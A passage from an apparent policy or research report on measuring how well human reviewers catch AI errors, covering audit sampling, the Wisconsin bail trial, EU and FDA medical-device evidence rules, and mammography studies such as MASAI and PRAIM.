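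Auditing only the overrides may save money, but it doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed. Suppose software is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, and reviewers have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%. They make 374 overrides, and checking them all reveals the 80 errors they caught. The other 120 errors are among the 9,626 outputs they accepted. A random sample of 1,000 of those outputs would contain about 12 errors, so the auditor could conclude only that the catch rate is probably between 30% and 60%.

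Comparing reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones can also mislead. If the software sends only doubtful cases to people, the reviewed cases are harder and may still contain more errors after review, even if the reviewers are good. For a fair comparison, the deployer has to choose at random which cases people review.

A threshold can sometimes substitute for random choice. If people review every application that scores below 0.80, the applications at 0.79 and 0.81 should be very similar, so a difference in their error rates is probably due to review. This comparison doesn't show how review affects applications with much lower scores, such as 0.30.

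### Staged rollouts and randomised trials

In a staged rollout, a welfare agency with 20 offices could introduce human review in four of them each quarter, in random order. At any date, it could compare how often benefits were wrongly refused in offices with review and in those still waiting for it. This design fits the way large organisations introduce new procedures anyway. If the keenest offices volunteer to go first, though, any difference may be due to their managers. Results from the first few months may also be a poor guide to later ones, because staff take time to learn the work and may become less attentive once they are used to it.

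A randomised trial randomly assigns cases, reviewers or whole offices to different review arrangements and follows what happens to the people affected. Measuring the full effect of review would require one group in which the software's decisions take effect without it. That may be illegal or unethical when the stakes are high, but a trial could still compare a brief review with a thorough one. If the same reviewers, such as loan officers, handle cases in both groups, they can carry habits from one to the other. Assigning reviewers instead of cases avoids this but requires many more reviewers.

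*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials of people using AI. These trials are sometimes called "human uplift" studies, a term that *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) also uses. Uplift is what the AI adds to the person's work, so someone who copied the comparison from an uplift study to test oversight could run a sound trial that measures the AI's contribution instead of the overseer's.

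### When nobody knows what would have happened

If a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. An audit based on repayments would count the loans that went bad but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid, so a loan officer who refused nearly everyone would appear to perform very well.

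A bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept the losses, but a court can't release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the different design used in a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm in the trial scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and criminal record, but not race or gender.

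A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation for even-numbered cases and decided the odd-numbered ones without it. The law required a human decision, and the trial was possible because the judge made the final decision in every case.

Judges released people without cash bail in 705 of 948 cases with the printout and 705 of 943 without it. The overall effect on release decisions was therefore very small, although judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see it. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

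The table below gives the results for new crimes of any kind. "Released" means that the judge did not require cash bail.

| | Judge without recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider it a mistake to release someone who then commits a crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released. The first row shows how common the first mistake was. Nobody can count the second directly, because it depends on what people in the bottom row would have done if released.

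Random assignment solves part of this problem, because it lets us estimate the change in the number of mistakes, though not the number itself. Let S be the share of people who would commit no crime if released. S is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. Without the recommendation, judges released 52.4% of people who then committed no crime, so they must have required cash bail unnecessarily from S − 52.4%. With it, the figure is S − 53.1%. Subtracting one from the other removes S and shows that unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 percentage points.

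The changes in both kinds of mistake add up to a reduction of just under 2 points. The margin of uncertainty on these raw counts is about 7 points either way, so the recommendation could have helped noticeably, done nothing or done harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the characteristics of the people arrested, also found no significant difference.

The method depends on several assumptions. The recommendation must affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told somebody "the computer thinks you'll reoffend" and that changed what the person did. Seeing the printout in one case must also not change how the judge decides the next, which is why the analysis includes only each person's first case. Finally, the method treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if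 they would also commit the crime after paying bail.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but staff calculated its recommendation for every case. In 20.7% of the cases where judges did not see the recommendation, they released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the records show what those people did next. In another 9.4%, judges required cash bail from someone the algorithm would have released, so we don't know what those people would have done under the algorithm's recommendation.

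If 5% of the people in the 20.7% committed a new violent crime, the algorithm would have been wrong about the other 95%, and its error rate would be 18.6 percentage points higher than the judges'. Even if it were right about everyone in the 9.4% whose outcomes are unknown, it would close only about half of that gap. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to calculate the best and worst possible results for the algorithm. The range between them is narrow when judges rarely require bail after the algorithm recommends release.

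The same calculation works for any system that can produce a recommendation from the case records, including one that didn't exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a large language model, which also did worse than the judges. A bank could withhold scores from its loan officers at random and analyse the results in the same way. All the Wisconsin findings come from interim data covering the first 12 of the trial's 30 months.

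### How many cases

The catch rate is a share of the system's errors, so its precision depends on how many errors the study includes. To estimate a share p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points requires a sample of 385 errors. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, finding that many takes about 19,250 ordinary cases.

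| Margin | Errors needed | Cases if system wrong in 8% | Cases if system wrong in 2% | Cases if system wrong in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 1,213 | 4,850 | 19,400 |
| 5 points | 385 | 4,813 | 19,250 | 77,000 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 13,350 | 53,400 | 213,600 |

Experts have to check all 19,250 cases, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. At five minutes each, that takes one expert about 1,600 hours. Measuring the false override rate takes far fewer cases, because correct outputs are plentiful. If the rate is about 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,140 ordinary cases.

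With seeding, a deployer can write 385 wrong outputs in advance, so experts don't have to find them. Reviewers still need ordinary cases in between. If planted errors make up 2% of the workload, reviewers have to work through the same 19,250 cases to see them all. At 10%, 3,850 cases are enough, but reviewers then see errors about six times as often as usual, and the measured catch rate will probably be too high. A sensible compromise is to plant errors at a low rate over a long period and measure false overrides with a small random audit.

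Comparing two oversight arrangements takes a larger sample than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, a study needs about 385 errors in each group. A trial that measures only final decisions needs about 10,800 decisions in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.5%.

### Reviewers, subgroups and disputed answers

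These numbers are correct only if every decision is independent, but decisions by the same reviewer resemble each other. If each reviewer judges m errors, and a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between reviewers, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ten loan officers judge 385 errors between them and ρ is 0.05, the factor is about 2.9. The study is then as informative as one with 134 independent decisions, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to 8.5.

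More cases would help little, because with only ten officers the margin can't fall below about 7 points, however many errors each one sees. With 77 officers judging five errors each, it would be about 5.5 points. This matters most to a provider that wants to predict how loan officers at other banks will perform, and less to a bank that employs only those ten officers and wants to know about nobody else. Gaudeul and colleagues accounted for each professional making 12 choices. Treating the nearly 17,000 choices as if each came from a different person would have made the results look more certain than they were.

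Estimates for small subgroups are also imprecise. If one in ten applicants belongs to a minority, a sample of 385 errors will include about 39 from that group, and the group's margin of error will be 16 percentage points. A bank that has promised to protect the group needs to sample it more heavily. It should also be wary of a striking result found by testing many subgroups. If review has no effect and an analyst tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. Only 400 of the 1,891 people in the Wisconsin analysis were women, so Imai and colleagues were right to call the gender differences suggestive.

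Mistakes in the reference standard distort the measured catch rate most when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 100 of them. The expert panel recognises all 200 but also wrongly counts 1% of the correct outputs as errors, which adds 98. Reviewers rightly leave nearly all of those 98 alone, and the panel counts each one they leave as a miss. The measured catch rate is then about 35%, while the true rate is 50%.

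Two experts should therefore judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and the report should state how often they disagreed. It helps to test their agreement on a small sample first. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate images, the screeners' agreement was 0.85 on whether a threat was in an impossible position, but only 0.04 on whether it looked distorted, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. No deployer should base a catch rate on a judgement with so little agreement. Deployers shouldn't leave out every disputed case either, because those are often the hardest, and reviewers will look better without them. Reporting the catch rate with and without the disputed cases shows how much they affect it.

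### Fixing the analysis in advance

Anyone who analyses a study after seeing the results can make them look better by dropping a difficult week, changing the weight given to missed errors, or stopping data collection when the figures look good. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. Kelly and colleagues include transparency in one of their five principles for trials, and Gaudeul and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly.

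A deployer should record the main measure, the reference standard, the subgroups, the sample size, the rules for excluding cases, the pass mark and the treatment of uncertainty in a dated document. Suppose a credit-scoring company can accept the remaining risk only if loan officers catch at least 75% of errors. If they catch 80% of 385 independent errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 84%, and the company has good evidence that they meet the standard. At 78%, the interval starts just below 74%, so the company needs a larger study or a safer system.

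## What medical regulators accept as evidence

Some software marks suspicious areas on mammograms and leaves the radiologist to decide which patients to call back. To sell it in the EU, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check medical devices. To sell it in the US, the company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In both places, the company must provide some evidence about the radiologist as well as the software.

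| Question about the radiologist | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Can they use the software without dangerous mistakes? | Required | Required if a mistake could cause serious harm |
| Do they read more accurately with it? | Depends on what the company claims | Usually expected, from a study of radiologists with and without it |
| How many of its errors do they catch? | No figure required | No figure required |
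| Are their patients healthier as a result? | Rarely tested | Rarely tested |

### The EU file

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the company gathers evidence that its device is safe, works as intended and benefits patients. A better diagnosis counts as a benefit, so a company whose software reads mammograms doesn't have to show that fewer women die. It could test the software on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. Having radiologists read the same mammograms with the software would give a better idea of how it will perform in a hospital, but the company can choose its methods if the notified body accepts them.

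The Regulation also requires usability engineering, which means studying how people use a device and changing the design to prevent their mistakes. For example, a radiologist might assume that a breast with no mark is healthy. The company could reword the on-screen text and then test whether radiologists still make that mistake.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national regulators, has published non-binding answers, numbered 2025-6, on how these duties fit with the AI Act (MDCG, 2025). The group encourages companies to keep one technical file for both laws. Notified bodies check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. According to the group, the AI Act requires companies to validate a device's human oversight, which device law alone does not. This is the closest EU guidance comes to requiring a test of the radiologist, but it includes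 no method, sample size or pass mark. A company could probably satisfy a notified body with its usability tests.

MDCG also treats oversight as a way of controlling risk, and warns that more oversight is not always safer. For example, a surgeon who interrupts a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical moment might endanger the patient. A company that relies on people to intervene should therefore test what happens when they do.

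Once the software is on sale, the company must keep collecting clinical data, which is called post-market clinical follow-up. The AI Act also requires the company to watch for interactions with other AI systems where relevant. In its answers, MDCG does not ask the company to collect hospitals' records of overrides and biopsy results, which the company would need to calculate the radiologists' catch rate.

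Outside review is limited in two ways. For medium-risk devices, which would probably include this software, notified bodies examine the technical files of only a sample of a company's products, so a company with several similar products could get its certificate before anyone outside had read the file on this one. If a hospital builds the software itself and uses it only on its own patients, no notified body is involved. The software then isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the duty to design it for effective oversight doesn't apply, even though the hospital's radiologists could miss the same cancers.

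### Which EU law should cover devices

The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. Medical device law is in Section A, so the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For laws in Section B, the Commission has to work similar duties into the product law instead.

The European Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, Medical Device Network reported. The Commission had proposed only a delay, while national governments in the Council wanted devices to remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. The Council prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Devices therefore stayed fully under the AI Act when the 2026 amendments took effect, though the Act's requirements for them start later.

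The Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to simplify device law, COM(2025) 1023, would still make the move. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded support from several governments and said that Parliament hoped to vote in early 2027. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so for now a company should plan for both laws.

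*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry group MedTech Europe, argues that a separate check of the AI would repeat work without making patients safer. For instance, a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety under device law. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a notified body can check compliance with device law and the AI Act in one procedure. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, made this point after the May 2026 deal, but worried that its members might need fresh authorisation under the AI Act, which could cause delays.

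Critics doubt that the duties would survive the move. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. TÜV-Verband, which represents German companies that earn money from testing and certification, said after the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

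The German Medical Association (2026) offered to accept the move to device law if legislators also carried over the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the hospital's duties under Article 26. Device law deals mainly with manufacturers, so a transfer without Article 26 would keep the rules about the device's interface but lose those about the staff who use it.

### What the FDA wants to know about users

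The FDA's advice on AI devices is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it published as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalized. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, up from the lower of two priority groups the year before. Even the final version will not be binding, so a company may use another approach that meets the law.

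In the draft, performance validation measures how accurately the device works, and human factors validation tests whether its intended users can use it safely. A company must do human factors validation if the device involves a "critical task", one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Noticing a mark on a mammogram probably qualifies. If the company finds no critical task, it may not need to submit a human factors validation report, but it can still test usability to show that its safeguards work.

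In an appendix on usability, the FDA notes that a radiologist may be unable to check a complex model's reasoning, even with full information about how the model works. The FDA expects more errors when users have little training in interpreting such outputs or have to act urgently, when the output has no evident biological explanation, and when updates keep changing the model. It recommends testing whether users can find the important information and apply it when making clinical decisions.

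Human factors tests are usually small. The FDA's general guidance on them recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If a confusing screen misleads one radiologist in ten, a test with 15 radiologists has a 79% chance of including at least one whom it misleads. A test of this size is large enough to find faults in a design, but it has far too few people and cases to estimate a catch rate.

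### Reader studies and the human-AI team

Performance validation can cover the radiologist too. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The seventh is to judge how well the "human-AI team" performs when a person is in the loop, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". The principle doesn't specify what to compare the team with.

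In its draft, the FDA asks whether the intended user performs at least as well with the new device as alone or with another device. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study that compares their accuracy with and without it. Equal performance can be enough for some devices, such as one that only saves time. Section 892.2090 of the federal device regulations, which covers software that both detects and characterises lesions, is binding and stricter. It requires results showing that readers improve when they use the software.

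The table below shows what such a study might find with 100 women who have cancer and 100 who don't.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 75 | 12 |
| Software alone | 85 | 30 |
| Radiologists with software | 82 | 12 |

The company would compare the first and last rows. With the software, radiologists find seven more cancers and call back no more healthy women, which is a good result and a strong case for clearance. Only the last two rows show what the radiologists' review adds to the software, and the effect depends on the kind of error. Their review loses three cancers overall but spares 18 healthy women a call-back. The loss of three could arise, for example, if the radiologists found six of the 15 cancers that the software missed but dismissed nine of the 85 that it marked.

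Cancer is much rarer in screening populations than in this study. Among 10,000 women with 80 cancers, at the same rates, review would lose two or three cancers and spare nearly 1,800 women a needless call-back. Many people, though not all, would accept that trade-off. The company already has the data to calculate it, because the FDA says a submission may need to include the software's performance alone as well as the team's. The FDA does not ask for the catch rate by name in the draft, so a hospital that wants it should ask the company for the results split by whether the software was right.

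The FDA's appendix on performance also includes safeguards against making a device look better than it is. The company should set the study plan, sample size and criteria for success before the study begins. The radiologists must not know the true diagnoses, and the experts who establish those diagnoses must not see the software's output. The company should base its main claim on a 95% confidence interval, because an average alone doesn't show how much the result could vary by chance. It should also report results by sex, age, race, hospital and equipment, and by users' skill where relevant.

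Accuracy figures can also mislead when software rejects images as too poor to analyse, because some of those may be clear images of difficult cases. The FDA describes two hypothetical skin-disease detectors with the same diagnostic model, one of which appears more accurate only because it rejects more images. It recommends recalculating the results as if the software had got every rejected case wrong. If software rejects 10% of images and classifies 90% of the rest correctly, its accuracy in this worst case is 81%. The same check would be useful for reviewers who can pass difficult cases to a colleague.

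### A stricter rule in medicines factories

Drug manufacturing rules deal more directly with the person who checks the output. In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on draft Annex 22, a new chapter on AI for the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. For example, a factory might use software to look for glass particles in vials of an injectable drug and have a worker make the final decision. If the factory tested the software less thoroughly because the worker was there, the draft would require it to define the worker's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the worker's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk and on how well the factory had tested the software, someone might have to check every output.

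This treats the reviewer as part of the process that must be shown to work. Factories already have to show this for people who inspect vials by eye. Annex 1 of the same guide requires these inspectors to requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, under conditions that account for fatigue and line speed. Hospitals could run what is effectively the same seeded-case test with old mammograms, although missed tumours are harder to collect in quantity than cracked vials.

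The draft also restricts the technology more than device law does. It would exclude generative AI from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, a qualified person would have to make sure the outputs are suitable.

### Decision support and generative AI

The US Congress exempted software from FDA review if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them and don't rely mainly on them. A company whose software reads a patient's notes and recommends a biopsy might qualify, but the mammography company can't, because the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

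The FDA issued revised final guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) identifies the new policy on software that gives a single recommendation as the most important change. Under the 2022 version, only software that offered a list of options could qualify. Critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate.

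The old rule may not have protected patients much. In the experiment on low-confidence questions described earlier, showing people an AI's two most likely answers did little to help them when the AI was wrong. Both versions of the rule have a larger weakness, which is that the exemption depends on whether clinicians *can* review the basis of a recommendation, and a doctor with four minutes per patient may never do so even when it is possible.

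Generative AI makes the clinician's role harder to define, because one product might draft a report, answer a patient's question and order a test. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no requirements, and the agency plans to draft guidance during the current fiscal year. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as "competency-based".

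In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), sent in October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but asked the FDA to refine them. The Chamber wanted the agency to use them when deciding how much evidence to expect, and to exclude software that isn't legally a device. It also argued that the design should center on clinician oversight and what is practical for hospitals.

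If adding a clinician lowers a device's position on the scale of independence, and devices lower on the scale need less evidence, companies will have a reason to promise review that may not work. The FDA could avoid this by counting review only if the company has tested it. An AI that drafts radiology reports might then count as supervised if radiologists corrected, say, 80% of the serious errors planted in its drafts.

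At a conference in Boston in October, officials from the FDA and Britain's MHRA discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. For ordinary devices, Britain accepts the EU's CE mark, so the mammography company could sell there using its European file.

### How many devices have been tested on patients

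The evidence that exists depends a good deal on what regulators require. Lunde (2026), in *PLOS Digital Health*, used the FDA's database and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology to count the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found 1,357. Lunde then searched the American trial register ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical paper index PubMed for studies of each device.

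| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies, 62%, were observational, and many had small and similar groups of patients.

These figures include only studies that a search could link to a device, so they may be too low. The search would have missed a trial registered only in Germany, or one that used a product's earlier name. But even if it missed nine out of every ten devices with outcome studies, the true number of such devices would be about 30, or 2%.

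The count also doesn't show that the other 1,323 devices lack evidence. Companies often submit reader studies of stored images to the FDA without publishing them, and these studies are not prospective trials. Not every device needs a trial that measures effects on patients' health. Software that sharpens an image or measures the size of an organ could reasonably rely on tests of accuracy. The low figure is more worrying for software that influences who gets a biopsy.

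Lunde blames poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a route to market in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA's draft allows an AI device to be equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A company that can get clearance this way has little reason to pay for a trial that might fail.

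There is a serious case for clearing devices first and learning more later. A trial long enough to measure deaths from breast cancer would take many years, and by the end the company might have replaced the software several times. If software finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, as in the German study, a country that screens a million women a year finds about 1,000 fewer cancers for each year it waits to use the software, although more than half of those could be ductal carcinoma in situ. The Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

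The EU is also moving in this direction. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would widen the types of evidence a manufacturer can use and make audits more flexible. Governments broadly support this, but the Council of the EU reported that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications, and stressed the need for robust monitoring after sale.

The argument for speed depends on that monitoring happening. Many of the devices in Lunde's count had been on sale for years, long enough for later trials to appear. Companies may have monitored their products in ways that trial registers don't record, but patients and hospitals can't judge that evidence without seeing it. Also, once every hospital uses the software, researchers can no longer compare it with ordinary care.

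A regulator could clear the mammography software based on a good reader study, then require the company to roll it out in stages, in random order, and publish the results by a fixed date. Patients would get the software sooner than if everyone waited for a long trial. To learn about the radiologists as well, the regulator would have to require logs of what the software marked and what each radiologist decided before and after seeing the marks.

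## What studies of clinicians using AI have found

Few clinical studies of AI measure both how well doctors perform with the AI and how well the AI performs alone, so few can show what a doctor's review adds. The table shows what the main studies measured.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, breast screening in Sweden | Yes | Yes | No |
| PRAIM, breast screening in Germany | Yes | Yes | For some images, by calculation |
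| Mammograms with planted wrong suggestions | No | Yes | Set by the researchers |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Yes, before and after routine AI use | No | No |
| Microsoft's simulated cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Written cases with GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 had a second reader, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

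*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The reading workload fell by 44%.

A higher detection rate would be less reassuring if more cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 and 93 women in groups of about 53,000. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI narrowly passed.

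ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* told readers that AI reduces the rate of diagnosis in the following years by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that, because a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread further (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptions of what they saw.

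Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Interval cancers count as misses, so the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), where 6.4 is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women and 1.55 is the number of interval cancers. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, because the AI group had 1.4 more of those per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers.

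Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so the figures, taken at face value, suggest that about 1.2 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women would not have been found before the next screening. Finding some of these cancers one screening round earlier may have made them easier to treat, but others might never have made the woman ill. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many were of each kind.

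The MASAI trial is good evidence that a screening programme can replace many of its second readers with this software. But it had no group in which the software decided alone, so we can't tell from it what the remaining radiologist adds. The radiologist who reads an examination with a score of 4 may be finding cancers that the software scored too low, or may hardly ever change the result.

Norwegian data give some idea of how many cancers that radiologist has to find. *Performance across different versions* compares two versions of Transpara on past examinations from Norway's screening programme. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers going to a single radiologist would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. This improvement would also make the single reader's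 task harder in one respect, because people tend to miss targets that seldom appear. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

### The German study

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it. The study again compares doctors with and without AI, but for 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used it.

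Letting radiologists choose which viewer to use caused a serious problem, because the more suspicious cases tended to end up in the control group. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer initially couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and because mixing viewers made it awkward to show everyone's annotations at the consensus conference.

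The researchers changed their analysis plan and gave most weight to situations in which a radiologist was about equally likely to use either viewer. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
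| Women called back, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists using AI called back more women than the control group before statistical adjustment, but slightly fewer after it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment method on simulated data and on a placebo comparison, where it correctly found almost no effect. These checks are reassuring, but the call-back result still depends on the statistical model. The team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software. The finding on cancer detection is more secure because MASAI, which unlike this study assigned women at random, found an effect in the same direction.

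PRAIM is more informative than MASAI about human review because the software recorded what radiologists did when it disagreed with them. The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on examinations they had judged unsuspicious and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 541 came back for tests and 204 had cancer. If every alert had led directly to a call-back, all 2,233 women would have returned, so human judgement may have spared nearly 1,700 women a visit.

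The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it takes two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of those women had cancer. If 5% did, the radiologists would have dismissed 58 cancers that the software had flagged. If almost none did, their rejections would be a clear success. Most software for reviewers could keep a similar record of rejected alerts, and it is hard to evaluate a review team without one.

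Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, and they spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination. If both radiologists took that long, they spent about 170 hours for every cancer found. The same calculation for the other examinations, at 67 seconds each, gives about two and a half hours per cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if radiologists had not read the examinations tagged "normal", the programme would have kept nearly all of the improvement in detection and cut call-backs to 15% below the control group's. This estimate is the closest either screening study comes to testing the AI alone. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere, provided it told women that software alone might read their images.

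### Errors that doctors let through

The screening studies show how a whole programme performs. To study how doctors respond to wrong advice, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, and the simplest way is to create the wrong advice themselves.

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

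The table uses the figures *Augmentation or erosion?* gives for the experiment. The third column is the catch rate. The last column is overall accuracy, calculated for a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, as this one was in the main set.

| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
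| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who followed every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, by one percentage point. They caught wrong suggestions at more than twice the rate of the inexperienced group, but they also changed about 18% of the correct suggestions to wrong ones. If the system had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have left these radiologists with 79% accuracy.

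That calculation makes the radiologists look worse than they would in a clinic, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same care. Rating a healthy breast as category 2 instead of 1 counts as an error in the experiment, but the woman goes home either way. The fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion is more worrying and too large to dismiss, although its exact size may differ in real screening, where software makes far fewer errors and mistakes have consequences.

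AI can mislead doctors by marking nothing on an image that shows cancer. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

This experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. But unlike the first experiment, it compared the same readers with and without AI, so it can show that doctors did better alone than with AI on these cases. A hospital therefore has to measure the catch rate with the software running, because radiologists who recognise most difficult cancers unaided may miss them when the software marks nothing.

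A warning system can miss cases for a long time without anyone noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The model warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse can dismiss a false alert but has nothing to override when no alert appears. Staff who saw one patient at a time were also badly placed to notice how often the model missed cases.

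Language models add another difficulty, because they can generate reasons for a wrong answer. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a model when they wished. Some of the doctors were given advice that contained serious errors in three of the cases. They reasoned less accurately than those given the model's ordinary advice, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

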